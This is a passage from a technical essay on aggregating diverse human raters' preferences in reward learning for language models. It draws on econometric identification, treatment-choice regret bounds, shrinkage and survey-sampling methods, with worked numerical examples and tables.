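With disagreeing raters, a developer could similarly train a model to predict how each group judges a response, and apply the welfare function only when choosing among candidate responses. Changing *w* from 1 to 3 would then switch the choice from T to U without any retraining. Gans's theorem doesn't cover this case, which involves many possible responses and more than one person's preferences. The design also takes more computing time for each answer, and it can't select a response outside the candidates. Its main advantage is that the weights would be visible and easy to revise.

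It also allows users to choose for themselves. Opocher describes work by Ida and colleagues in which a planner decides, for each type of person, whether to assign a treatment, withhold it or let the person choose. Mixing these approaches did better than using either assignment or free choice for everyone. A user who wants comments on a draft could say how blunt the comments should be, and group A could then have S and group B could have V. Distributional weights are needed where people must share one answer, or where the model can't predict which answer a user would want.

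## Collecting feedback that can identify the chosen welfare

The last section assumed that people's utilities were known. A developer sees only what raters report, and some kinds of report can't show which response is best, however many raters there are. Econometricians call this a problem of identification, which is separate from sampling error. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. If two populations would produce exactly the same data but differ in welfare, the data don't identify welfare.

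### One comparison per rater

Preference datasets often don't record who made which comparison, so the developer has to treat each one as coming from a new, anonymous rater. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, response *y* is worth 2 to everyone, while *y*′ is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Each response wins 50% of comparisons, as it would in a second population where both were worth 2 to everyone. Average utility is 2 for both responses in both populations, so a developer who maximises it doesn't need to tell the populations apart. One who maximises Nash welfare does, because the geometric mean for *y*′ is 1.73 in the first population and 2 in the second.

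Hesitation doesn't help here. If one rater values *y*′ more by *g* and another values it less by *g*, they pick it with probabilities σ(η*g*) and 1 − σ(η*g*), which average to one half for any *g*. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) extends this to every pair. If half of the raters weight a response's features by θ and the other half by −θ, every response wins half of its comparisons with every other, so no choice of prompts or pairs would distinguish this population from an indifferent one.

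Comparisons can also fail to identify the average, as the first section showed for two responses. With four responses, the ambiguity can extend to all of them. The table below keeps group A's utilities from the running example and changes group B's.

| Group B's utilities for S, T, U, V | Best response by average utility |
|---|---|
| 0.00, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | S (0.60) |
| 0.00, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 (as before) | T (0.65) |
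| 0.00, 0.10, 0.80, 0.90 | U (0.77) |
| 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 1.00 | V (0.64) |

Group B ranks the responses in the same order in every row. If raters always pick the response they value more, all four rows produce identical comparisons.

The same thing happens with raters who hesitate. Suppose η = 1 and everyone values *y* 0.41 more than *y*′, so each rater picks it 60% of the time. In a second population, 80% of raters value *y* 1.10 more and pick it 75% of the time, while the other 20% value it 6.91 less and pick it 0.1% of the time. *y* also wins 60% of comparisons in this population, but raters value it 0.50 less than *y*′ on average, instead of 0.41 more.

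A developer who can choose the pairs may be able to recover the average by comparing responses that are nearly alike. For tiny gaps, as for small η, the win rate depends only on the average gap. In the earlier example with utilities of +1 and −4, the option won 51.7% of comparisons although its average was −0.5. If the developer could shrink everyone's gap to a tenth of its size, the option would win only 48.8%, which correctly ranks it below the fallback. But distinguishing 48.8% from 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 7,000 comparisons, and the developer would need a response that differs from the fallback exactly a tenth as much for everyone.

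### What a third response adds

Suppose that three responses differ only in bluntness, which is −1, 0 or +1. Half of the raters have a taste for bluntness of θ = 2 and half of θ = −2, so the raters split 50–50 on every pair. Now suppose that each rater picks the best of the three. Under the multinomial logit, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. The middle response then gets 12% of the choices and the other two get 44% each. If all the raters were indifferent, each response would get a third.

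The reason is visible in a short expansion. Let one response differ from two identical ones by a small amount *x* of a single feature. Its share of choices is

1/3 + (2/9) · E[θ] · *x* + (1/27) · E[θ²] · *x*² + …

The squared term shows how much tastes vary. With only two responses, the share is ½ + E[θ]*x*/4 − E[θ³]*x*³/48 + …, which has no squared term from which to measure that variation.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved a general result for a model that economists had used for three decades to study consumer demand. Utility in that model is the weighted sum of features from earlier sections, and the weights θ vary across people in an unknown way. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for reward learning. One choice per rater from three or more responses identifies the whole distribution of θ, under three further conditions:

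- The distribution of θ doesn't have extremely fat tails, so that its moments (the averages of θ, θ² and so on) pin it down.
- The features of the responses vary in every direction around zero. Small variation is enough.
- A rater's θ is independent of the features of the responses they see.

Even when the distribution of θ is identified, it can be hard to estimate. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that, in this model, the data carry so little information about the quantiles of θ, or about the share of people below a cutoff, that no well-behaved estimator's error can shrink as fast as 1/√*n*. A sample large enough to estimate averages and variances accurately may be too small to do the same for the tail of the distribution, which a developer needs to know to maximise the utility of the worst-off 10%.

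### The test on personality data

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated raters. They used 990 phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. Type 1 raters, 30% of the total, like openness and extraversion and dislike neuroticism. Type 2, another 30%, have exactly the opposite tastes. Type 3, the remaining 40%, like conscientiousness and agreeableness. Each rater chose once from either two or three phrases. In the data from choices between two phrases, types 1 and 2 cancel out, as if 60% of raters were indifferent.

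The researchers then fine-tuned a small language model, Mistral 7B, in several ways. EM-DPO (described in a later section) sorts raters into clusters while it trains a policy for each cluster. Cluster DPO first groups raters by the text they chose and then trains a policy for each group. In the table, each type's score comes from the policy that suits it best. The reward margin measures how much more the training favoured phrases that the type prefers than phrases it rejects.

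| Method | Margin, type 1 | Margin, type 2 | Margin, type 3 | Accuracy, type 1 | Accuracy, type 2 | Accuracy, type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three-way | 0.152 | 0.423 | 0.729 | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two-way | 0.116 | 0.134 | 0.585 | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Cluster DPO, three-way | 0.246 | 0.257 | 0.688 | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Cluster DPO, two-way | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0.546 | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
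| One pooled policy | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.228 | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Trained on the true types | 0.977 | 1.226 | 0.696 | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With the algorithm held fixed, three-way feedback does better than two-way feedback in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is EM-DPO's accuracy on type 3, which is higher with two-way feedback, and the pooled policy's accuracy is even higher. No opposing type cancels out type 3, so it has the least to gain from a third option. For type 1, EM-DPO with three-way feedback has a smaller margin than Cluster DPO with two-way feedback, so the choice of algorithm can matter more than the choice between two-way and three-way feedback.

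The results agree with the theorem but are weak evidence for it. A choice among three phrases carries up to 1.58 bits of information, compared with 1 for a choice between two, so three-way feedback might have produced higher accuracy even if both kinds identified the types. The settings list 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy was computed from that many, its standard error is about three percentage points, and several of the gaps could be noise. Even with three-way feedback, accuracy on the two opposed types is far below the 76–77% that training on the true types achieved. The simulated raters also followed the linear logit model exactly, which real raters won't do.

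### Two answers from the same rater

A developer who records which rater gave each answer can get similar information from ordinary pairs. Suppose the raters with θ = 2 and θ = −2 each choose between a blunt response and a moderate one on two different prompts. A rater who picks the blunt response once will probably pick it again, so each rater's two answers agree 79% of the time, compared with 50% in an indifferent population.

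Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, turn this into a general theorem. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of features, that raters always pick the response they value more, and that the developer can produce a pair of responses whose features differ in any desired direction *q*. If the developer draws *q* at random, the directions to which a given rater says yes fill the half of the space around that rater's own θ, so they average out to a vector that points along θ:

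E[*q* · 1{θ · *q* ≥ 0}] = *c* · θ

Averaging over raters then gives *c* times the average θ. One comparison per rater is therefore enough to identify average welfare, unlike in the table above, where the developer had only four fixed responses. But *c* shrinks with the square root of the number of features, from 0.32 for two features to about 0.006 for 4,096, so with many features each answer is a very weak signal of the average.

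Two comparisons identify the entire distribution of θ, and therefore the variance of utilities, which one comparison doesn't identify. Ge and colleagues use the variance in a welfare function that subtracts α times the standard deviation of utility from the average. In the running example, this function selects T if α is below 0.35, U if it is between 0.35 and 1.02, and V if it is higher. A developer who cares about spread therefore needs the second comparison to choose among them.

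Asking raters whether they *strongly* prefer one response can replace the two questions, provided that "strongly" means the same size of gap for every rater. Anthropic's early eight-point scale recorded such answers, but training only on which response won discards them.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses no features. It takes a fixed list of responses and assumes that people's utilities for them follow a joint normal distribution. If all the means are equal, people split 50–50 on every pair whatever the correlations, so pairwise choices can't reveal whether people who like one response also like another. Best-of-three choices identify all the means and correlations, apart from the zero and the unit of the scale. The number of choices needed grows with the square of the list's length because every pair has to appear often enough, so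 the method suits a short list better than open-ended text.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tried it on ratings and rankings of sushi, jokes and films. Given one person's ranking of four items, they predicted which of two others the person would prefer. On the sushi data in which everyone ranked every item, the median accuracy was 68%, against 66% for a plain logit model that ignores correlations. On the jokes and most of the film data, the two models were about equally accurate. The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. Under the logit model, the best two kinds of sushi were fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people. With correlations included, sea urchin replaced the fatty tuna, because it is divisive but appeals to people who like tuna less.

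### Where the conditions are doubtful for language

Linear utility in a few broad features, such as length or bluntness, is plausible within one kind of prompt but less plausible across prompts. A person may want blunt comments on a draft and a gentle reply about a bereavement, so bluntness would need a separate weight for each kind of request, and the number of features would grow quickly. Ge and colleagues appeal to the hypothesis that language models' internal representations are rich enough to make preferences linear, which may be true, but those representations have thousands of dimensions.

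The features raters care about also have to vary across responses, and not always together. If a model is always polite, a developer can't learn from ratings of its responses how much raters value politeness. If its longer answers are also its more accurate ones, raters' tastes for length and accuracy are hard to separate. A developer could write prompts that make the model vary one feature at a time, though it is unclear how well a model can lengthen an answer without changing anything else.

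Independence holds if the developer assigns prompts and responses to raters at random. It fails when people write their own prompts. Suppose programmers like terse answers and mostly ask about code. A model fitted to their choices may predict that everyone wants terse answers about code, even though the data mostly reflect the preferences of programmers. Sending medical prompts to doctors or letting raters skip tasks they dislike causes the same problem.

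In a three-way choice, the logit formula predicts that an indifferent rater picks each response a third of the time. But if two responses are near-copies, such a rater may well first choose between the two kinds of answer, and so pick the third response half the time. The theorem uses such departures from one third to identify the spread of tastes, so near-copies could make an indifferent population look divided. Economists have known about this weakness of the logit since 1960. Removing near-copies before raters see the responses would reduce the problem.

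Even a perfect estimate from three-way choices doesn't settle how to compare people, because a rater who reads carefully can make the same choices as one who cares strongly. Ge and colleagues avoid the question by giving every rater's θ the same length, which is a convention about how much each person counts, like those in the previous section. Choices also don't determine the zero point of each person's utility. Shirali and colleagues show that, under weak assumptions, only a weighted sum can give the same ranking for every set of utilities consistent with people's choices. Nash welfare fails this test, and the linear model avoids the problem only by assuming that a response whose features are all zero has zero utility for everyone.

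### Asking how much raters care

Ratings could remedy this, since a rater who gives one response 90 and another 20 has reported both a level and a gap. But people use scales differently, with some keeping to the middle and others using the ends, and a rater who has just seen a terrible answer may be generous to the next one. If group B used only a third of the scale in the running example, its reported utilities would be a third of the true ones and S would score higher than T. Standardising each rater's ratings removes these effects but has the same drawback as the scaling conventions in the previous section.

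Response times are harder to exaggerate, at least for raters who don't know that anyone is timing them. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A rater accumulates noisy evidence about two responses, at an average rate *v* equal to the gap in utility, and decides when the total reaches *b* or −*b*. The probability of picking the first response is σ(2*bv*), so the Bradley–Terry model still describes the choices, with η = 2*b*. The average time to decide is

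*b* · tanh(*bv*) / *v*

which falls as the gap grows in either direction. In the example with utilities of +1 and −4, the raters who dislike the option decide in about half the time. If they disliked it at −400, they would decide about 185 times as fast as the others, whereas the win rate would hardly move.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time that makes the weighted choices average to the mean utility gap. The method requires only one anonymous choice per rater. They estimate *b* from the fastest responses. In simulations and on data about choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, the method did as well as one given *b* in advance, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased however much data there was.

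The main assumption is that *b* is the same for everyone. A rater who waits for twice as much evidence takes two to four times as long over the same pair, and the method would count their preferences as weaker than they are. Reading time is also an obstacle, because two 400-word answers take more than three minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and differences in reading speed could easily exceed the time spent deciding. The paper discusses adjustments for both problems but doesn't test the method on comparisons of language-model responses, and the standard datasets of such comparisons don't yet record times. The method seems most promising for short responses.

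A third approach is to ask raters what they would give up. If they are asked about gambles, a member of group A in the running example would find T as good as a 92% chance of S and an 8% chance of V. A member of group B would find T as good as a 40% chance of V and a 60% chance of S. Such answers identify each person's utilities on a scale from their own worst response to their own best, but not how large the difference between worst and best is for one person compared with another. Asking about money or waiting time gives a common unit, though rich people value a dollar less and busy people value a minute more. Hypothetical answers can also be insensitive to the amount at stake. In an American survey from the early 1990s, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

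A developer could collect cheap comparisons from most raters, and collect ratings, response times and trades from a small random subsample. Each method fails in a different way, so if all three suggest that group B cares more about a kind of question, differences in how raters use the rating scale are unlikely to be the explanation.

### Sampling the raters

None of these methods corrects for raters who don't resemble users, the problem raised in the first section. An econometrician would begin by defining the target population, which might be everyone who uses the model or everyone its answers affect. It also matters whether the unit is a person or a conversation, since an average over conversations gives someone who has a hundred conversations a day a hundred times the weight of someone who has one.

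If some people are more likely than others to become raters, the standard correction is to weight each rater by the inverse of their chance of inclusion, the same kind of weighting that empirical welfare maximisation uses. Suppose group B is 40% of users but only 15% of raters in the running example, and the developer has somehow measured everyone's utilities. The unweighted averages are 0.85 for S and 0.84 for T, so the developer would pick S. Giving each rater from group A a weight of 0.60/0.85 = 0.71 and each rater from group B a weight of 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 restores the true averages of 0.60 and 0.65. The weighting reduces precision, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 671 drawn evenly. The developer should also correct for raters who do more comparisons than others, or the most prolific will dominate.

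Applying the same weights to the logistic loss of a pooled reward model corrects the win rates but not the rule for combining them. In this example, S's win rate against T would fall from 85% to the correct 60%, but S would still rank first.

Weighting can't correct for the absence of a group that has no chance of being sampled, because there are no raters to weight up. Similarly, if group B's raters never see medical prompts, the developer has to guess their views on medical answers from group A's views or from group B's views on other subjects. Every group therefore needs a positive, and preferably not tiny, chance of judging every kind of comparison. Weighting by age, sex and country also assumes that raters resemble non-raters of the same age, sex and country. People who do paid online tasks may be more patient with long answers than their neighbours, a difference that census variables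 would not capture.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released a richer dataset, PRISM, in 2024. It has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, including samples chosen to match the British and American censuses. They held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and gave about 68,000 ratings on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect". At the start of a conversation, a participant typically saw replies from up to four randomly chosen models. The dataset links each rating to an anonymous identifier and the rater's survey answers, so a researcher has about 45 ratings per rater, far more than the two comparisons the theory requires.

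PRISM meets some of the conditions better than others. Random assignment gives every participant a chance of seeing each model. But participants wrote their own prompts, so tastes and topics are not independent, and two people seldom rated the same reply. To find out whether Kenyans and Canadians disagree about an answer, a researcher must assume that their ratings of different answers to different questions are comparable. Researchers could test that assumption if every participant also rated a small common set of replies.

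## Deciding how finely to group raters and how much data to collect

PRISM's 1,500 participants come from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country. A developer could estimate preferences country by country, merge countries into regions, or treat everyone as one group. People in a narrow group are more alike, but with only 20 raters, chance has a larger effect on the estimates.

Grouping is most useful when the model can tell which group a user belongs to, or what kind of prompt they typed, and can answer accordingly. If everyone must get the same answer, grouping can still help, because many welfare functions need each group's utilities. In an example from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), half of the population values three responses at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. These opposite tastes cancel out in pooled comparisons, as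 in the previous section, but a developer who knows which half each rater belongs to can see that the middle response gives everyone ½, so it has the highest Nash welfare.

### The price of merging and the price of splitting

Manski's 2004 paper bounds the regret from both choices. The planner starts with fine groups *x*, merges them into coarser groups *c*, and gives each coarse group the treatment that did better in a randomised trial. Opocher sets out the bound on the planner's largest regret, relative to knowing the best treatment for every fine group:

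*M* · Σ *P*(*c*) · ρ(*c*) + 0.30 · *M* · Σ *P*(*c*) · √( Σ *P*(*x* | *c*)² · (1/*N*₁ₓ + 1/*N*₀ₓ) )

*M* is the length of the range of possible outcomes, *P*(*c*) is the share of people in group *c*, and *N*₁ₓ and *N*₀ₓ are the numbers of subjects from group *x* on each treatment. ρ(*c*) is the share of the smaller side when the fine groups within *c* are divided into two sides as evenly as possible.

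The part with ρ is the approximation term, the loss from treating unlike people alike. In the worst case one side gains *M* from the new treatment and the other loses *M*, so any single decision is wrong for at least a share ρ(*c*) of the group. More data does not reduce this loss. The part with the square root is the estimation term, the loss from small samples. Splitting every group removes the approximation term but increases the estimation term, by a factor of √*K* for *K* groups of equal size.

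Suppose the new treatment is a blunter style of answer, users rate answers from 0 to 1, and the model knows whether a user is in group A (60%) or group B (40%). With one style for everyone, the approximation term is 0.40. With a separate choice for each group, the bound is 0.43 if one rater from each group sees each style, and 0.35 if two raters from group A and one from group B see each style. Six raters are therefore enough to justify splitting. If the minority were 5% of users, justifying the split would take a little over 200 raters, about 10 of them from the minority.

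These numbers are so small because merging has such a bad worst case, in which one group's ratings rise from 0 to 1 and the other's fall from 1 to 0. Few developers would think a change of style could do this.

The estimation term also shows how to divide a fixed number of raters between groups. If each group is to get its own answer, the term is smallest when the number of raters from a group is proportional to its population share to the power 2/3. A group with 5% of the users should then supply about 12% of the raters. (A developer who wants the same precision for each group would need equal numbers, as a later section discusses.)

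### Why some limit on differences is necessary

In the 2009 paper, Stoye found the exact minimax-regret rule for this problem. If nothing limits how much groups may differ, the rule handles each group separately, and merging groups is never optimal. If groups are defined by a continuous trait, such as exact income, nobody in the sample belongs to the same group as the next person the planner must treat. With no data on that person's group, the planner following this rule ignores the trial and chooses each person's treatment by coin toss.

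To see why, suppose the planner gives the new treatment with probability *q*. If the new treatment is worth 1 to people with this income and the old one 0, the expected regret is 1 − *q*; if the values are reversed, it is *q*. The larger of these two regrets is smallest at *q* = ½. If the planner knows that the old treatment yields 0.7, the possible regrets are 0.3(1 − *q*) and 0.7*q*, and the best *q* is 0.3, which again doesn't depend on what the trial found.

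Long prompts, like exact incomes, rarely repeat, so users seldom type one that a rater has already seen. If a developer set no limit on how much rewards could differ between any two prompts, ratings on a billion earlier prompts would provide no information about the next one. Every reward model therefore relies on some assumption that similar prompts have similar rewards. The network's design and training impose such an assumption, but nobody states how large a difference in rewards it allows.

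*Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments* (Stoye, 2012) limits how much outcomes can differ between groups. When that limit is small enough, the exact minimax-regret rule combines the groups' data.

### Partial pooling

Stoye's results settle the cases where groups differ very little (pool them) or a great deal (separate them). Ishihara and Kurisu (2024), in *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice*, propose a rule for the cases in between. Let τ̂_g be the estimated gain for group *g* and τ̄ the average of the estimates over all groups. The planner adopts the treatment for group *g* if

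*w* · τ̂_g + (1 − *w*) · τ̄ > 0

A weight of *w* = 1 treats each group separately, and *w* = 0 pools them. Suppose the planner is willing to assume that no group's true gain is more than Δ from the average gain. Blending then biases the estimate by at most (1 − *w*)Δ, but reduces its standard error, *s*(*w*). Ishihara and Kurisu choose the *w* that minimises an upper bound on the worst-case regret:

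*s*(*w*) · *h*((1 − *w*)Δ / *s*(*w*)), where *h*(*a*) is the largest value of *t* · Φ(*a* − *t*)

With no bias, *h*(0) = 0.17, which gives the familiar 0.17 standard errors.

Suppose there are ten groups of equal size, each with 50 raters for each of the two styles of answer. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.10. The developer assumes Δ = 0.04.

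| Rule | Weight on the group's own estimate | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decision for each group | 1 | 0.017 |
| One decision for everybody | 0 | 0.020 |
| Shrinkage | about 0.5 | at most 0.015 |

The best weight on each group's own estimate rises with group size and reaches 1 at about 285 raters per group. This is far more than the handful that Manski's bound required, because the assumed limit makes pooling much less risky. If Δ were 0.01, the worst-case regret of making one decision for everybody would be about 0.005, less than a third of what it would be for separate decisions.

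The developer has to choose Δ, and Ishihara and Kurisu cite proofs that it can't be set automatically from the data. Setting it too high is safer than setting it too low. When all groups have the same standard error, a developer who sets Δ too high still does no worse than with separate decisions. One who sets it at 0.03 when the true value is 0.04 could do up to 1.67 times as badly, by Ishihara and Kurisu's bound.

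With many groups, the spread of the estimates is evidence of how much the groups differ. Opocher describes how Yamin applies this idea, known as empirical Bayes, to cash transfers for poor households. Yamin shows that treating the noisy estimates of each household's need as exact is inadmissible, meaning that another rule never has higher regret and sometimes has lower. A developer with raters from 75 countries could estimate a typical difference in the same way, but this would give little protection to a country unlike all the others.

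Shrinkage hurts small groups most when their tastes really are unusual, because their estimates are the noisiest and the rule moves them furthest towards the average. Ishihara and Kurisu also consider shrinking towards a regression on the groups' traits, which would move the estimate for young Kenyans towards those for other young people and other Kenyans rather than the overall average. That is better if the traits predict tastes. If they don't, the developer needs more raters from the group.

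### Prompts that nobody has rated

Shrinkage requires at least some data on each group. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kitagawa, 2026) considers a planner who has no data on the target population, only estimates from studies of other populations. The planner gives each study a weight and adopts the policy if the weighted sum of the estimates is positive. The paper uses 14 trials of job training in eight countries to decide whether Japan, the United Kingdom and Peru should adopt such a programme.

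Suppose a developer faces this problem with a new kind of prompt, and raters have compared two styles of answer on two older kinds. On the first kind, the gain from one style over the other is within 0.05 of the gain on the new prompts, but the estimate has a standard error of 0.20 because there are few comparisons. On the second, the gain may differ by up to 0.10, but the standard error is only 0.05. Relying on the closer kind alone gives a worst-case regret of 0.047, relying on the other alone gives 0.053, and weighting them equally gives 0.040.

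A reward model also combines evidence from old prompts to score new ones, but it weights the old prompts in whatever way minimises the training loss. Those weights depend heavily on which prompts are common in the data, and the common prompts may not be the ones most like the new prompt. Ishihara and Kitagawa's method requires an explicit limit on how much the target population can differ from those already studied, because without one the worst-case regret has no upper bound. They suggest deriving the limit from the confidence intervals of the existing studies. That works only if the new population differs from the old ones no more than the old ones differ from each other, and an unusual prompt may well differ more.

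### Guarantees for several parties

Two groups of researchers have proved bounds for reward learning from raters with different preferences. Zhong and colleagues call each source of preferences a party, which can be a person or a group, and assume the developer knows which party made each comparison. A party's reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features of a response. The weights differ between parties, but only along *k* directions, so a few broad tastes, such as a taste for bluntness, account for all the differences. The developer estimates these directions from all the parties' comparisons, and each party's position along them from that party's own comparisons.

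With *J* parties and *n* comparisons from each, the resulting policy's regret is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

*C* · √( (*k*² + *d* · *k*² · log *d* / *J* + log(*J*/δ)) / *n* )

*C* is a coverage coefficient, which is larger when the best policy produces responses unlike those the parties compared. If the parties provide unequal amounts of data, *n* is the number of comparisons from the party with the fewest, so a million comparisons from group A don't make up for having only 50 from group B.

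Fitting a separate reward model for each party would replace the inner bracket with *d*. With *d* = 4,096 features, five shared directions and δ = 5%, the bracket is about 8,550 for 100 parties, 890 for 1,000 and 120 for 10,000. If we ignore the unknown constants, sharing gives a better bound than separate models for 1,000 or 10,000 parties, but a worse one for 100. The theorem also requires *n* to be well above *d*, so each party would need well over 4,096 comparisons, whereas PRISM has about 45 ratings per person. A developer could raise *n* by treating whole countries as parties, but *J* would then be at most 75. Sharing may well help when each rater supplies only a few comparisons, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

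In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the developer learn the features too, and prove a bound of the same order when the features are linear. They also show that the number of comparisons needed from a newcomer depends mainly on *k*, provided that the developer has already learned the shared features accurately from earlier raters. Both sets of results require the existing raters' tastes to vary in all *k* directions. For example, if no existing rater likes terse answers, the model can't learn to represent a newcomer who does.

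Park and colleagues' other method sorts raters into clusters and fits one reward model to each. Their bound has the same trade-off as Manski's, in that more clusters make the estimates noisier while fewer clusters combine raters whose choices differ more. The sampling error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per rater, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Park and colleagues attribute this slow rate mainly to the need to cover every possible way of sorting the raters. More raters would surely help to estimate a cluster's tastes, but the bound's leading term doesn't shrink as raters are added, so the bound probably understates how well clustering works.

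| Result | How regret falls with *n* | What *n* is | What the data must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, shared directions | 1/√*n* | Comparisons from the party with the fewest | The best policy's responses, for every party |
| Park and colleagues, one policy per rater | 1/√*n* | Comparisons per rater | The responses of the policy that suits that rater |
| Park and colleagues, clusters | 1/*n*^(1/4) | Comparisons per rater | The responses of every possible policy |

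Neither method's worst-case regret can shrink much faster than 1/√*n*. Both papers prove that it is at least a constant times *C* · √(*k*/*n*), however many other parties there are.

Zhong and colleagues get the same rate whether the developer maximises the average, Nash welfare or the welfare of the worst-off party. In treatment choice, the bound became infinite for the worst-off person, because a planner with a sample of the population has almost no data on its worst-off member. Zhong and colleagues avoid this problem because they have a fixed list of parties and *n* comparisons from each.

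In a simulation with 24 parties, 24 features and three shared directions, Zhong and colleagues compared their shared reward model with separate and pooled models. The separate models improved as the data grew from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party, but always performed worse than the shared model. The pooled models remained much worse than the shared model, even when every party had equal weight, because no single reward function could represent the three clusters of tastes. These conditions favoured sharing, since the simulated parties followed the assumed model exactly and each had at least six times as many comparisons as there were features.

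### Counting people, not comparisons

The bounds above assume that a party's comparisons are independent. That is reasonable if the party is one person whose tastes are stable, but not if it is a group represented by a few raters. If ten raters from a country each make 1,000 comparisons, the developer can learn a lot about those raters' preferences but still not know much about the country's.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction. If each rater makes *m* comparisons and *c* is the correlation between two answers from the same rater, then

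Effective sample = total comparisons / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *c*)

In the earlier example of raters with strong tastes for or against bluntness, two answers from the same person agreed 79% of the time, which means a correlation of 0.58. With that correlation, 4,500 comparisons from 100 raters are worth about 170 independent ones, and collecting more from the same raters could never raise that number above 172. PRISM's 68,000 ratings would be worth about 2,500. The correlation depends on the question, and it is zero when each rater's answers vary as much as the population's, so every comparison then counts as independent.

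The cheapest way to estimate an average is to ask each rater for √[(cost of recruiting a rater / cost of a comparison) × (1 − *c*)/*c*] comparisons. If recruiting a rater costs as much as 20 comparisons, that is about four per rater when *c* is 0.58 and about 20 when it is 0.05. Learning individual tastes takes many more comparisons per rater. A sensible compromise would be to collect a few comparisons from each of many raters and several hundred from each member of a small panel. The developer could then use the panel to find the main directions of taste and the other raters to estimate how common each taste is.

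### Policies too rich for the simple bounds

The bound on regret for empirical welfare maximisation grows with √(*v*/*n*), where *v* is the VC dimension of the class of rules and *n* is the number of observations. With a million comparisons and a VC dimension of a billion, √(*v*/*n*) is about 32. Regret can't exceed 1 if outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative. Neural networks with VC dimensions that large do learn from data, so the VC dimension must be a poor measure of how much data they need.

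Zhong and colleagues get a usable number by assuming that the features are known and that every party's reward is exactly linear in them. This replaces billions of weights with a few thousand features, but the bound doesn't account for errors in the features. Park and colleagues' more general bound uses the covering number, a count of how many clearly different reward functions the class contains. Nobody knows a useful value of the covering number for a large network.

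Zhong and colleagues also drop the reward model and estimate each party's win rates directly, for a fixed list of responses. The bound on the policy's shortfall is proportional to the length of the list. For two parties and the four responses of the running example, the bound requires over six million comparisons per party, even with a coverage coefficient of 1, to guarantee with 95% probability that no rival policy's win rate against the chosen policy exceeds its loss rate by more than 0.1. The true requirement is surely far lower. The bound is useless for open-ended text because the list of possible responses is too long.

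### Optimising against an estimate

A policy trained to maximise an estimated reward will favour responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good and their estimated rewards have independent errors with the same standard error. The response with the highest estimate will, on average, look 3.2 standard errors better than it is. Reducing this overestimate to one original standard error would take about 10 times as much data. With a million responses, it would take 24 times as much.

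Errors are usually larger for responses unlike those that raters compared, and the coverage coefficient *C* reflects this. Regret is proportional to *C*/√*n*, so the effective sample size is *n*/*C*². Park and colleagues note that *C*² is at most the largest ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability in the data. In the running example, the trained policy wrote S 87% of the time and the reference model 25%, so if the data came from the reference model, the effective sample size is at least *n*/3.5. But if the reference model writes the best response once in a million times and the new policy writes it half the time, the effective sample size could be as low as *n*/500,000. The KL constraint limits this loss by keeping the policy close to the reference model.

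Both groups of researchers also choose the policy pessimistically. They collect all the reward functions consistent with the data, score each policy by the reward function least favourable to it, and choose the policy with the highest score. A simple version subtracts two standard errors from each estimate, so a response with an estimated reward of 0.70 and a standard error of 0.20 scores 0.30, while one with 0.65 and 0.03 scores 0.59. The data need to cover only the best policy's responses, because poorly covered alternatives get low scores. Park and colleagues' clustering method isn't pessimistic, so it needs coverage of every policy. The drawback of pessimism is that the model seldom produces unfamiliar responses, so the developer doesn't find out whether they would have been better.

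Under Nash welfare, pessimism can also give a group more influence because the developer collected too little data from it. Suppose the estimates in the running example equal the true utilities, with standard errors of 0.02 for group A and 0.15 for group B, which supplied fewer comparisons. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate leaves U with 0.71 for group A and 0.05 for group B, and V with 0.36 and 0.20. The response with the highest Nash welfare changes from U to V, group B's favourite. Under the plain average, the choice is still T, because each group's deduction is the same for every response.

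## Maximising average welfare from comparisons alone

Larger samples reduce the errors described in the last section, but they don't show how strongly each rater feels. Many developers have only ordinary, anonymous comparisons. A developer who wants to maximise the plain average of welfare can make up for the missing information by assuming something about how tastes vary, or can avoid that assumption and limit how bad the result could be.

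### Following the majority on each pair

A rater's gap between two responses is the difference in their utility to that rater. Aouad and colleagues assume that these gaps are symmetric around their average, so that as many raters have a gap 0.3 above the average as 0.3 below it, and likewise for any other distance. Normally distributed tastes, a common assumption in studies of consumer demand, satisfy this condition. Under symmetry, the response with the higher average utility wins most of the comparisons.

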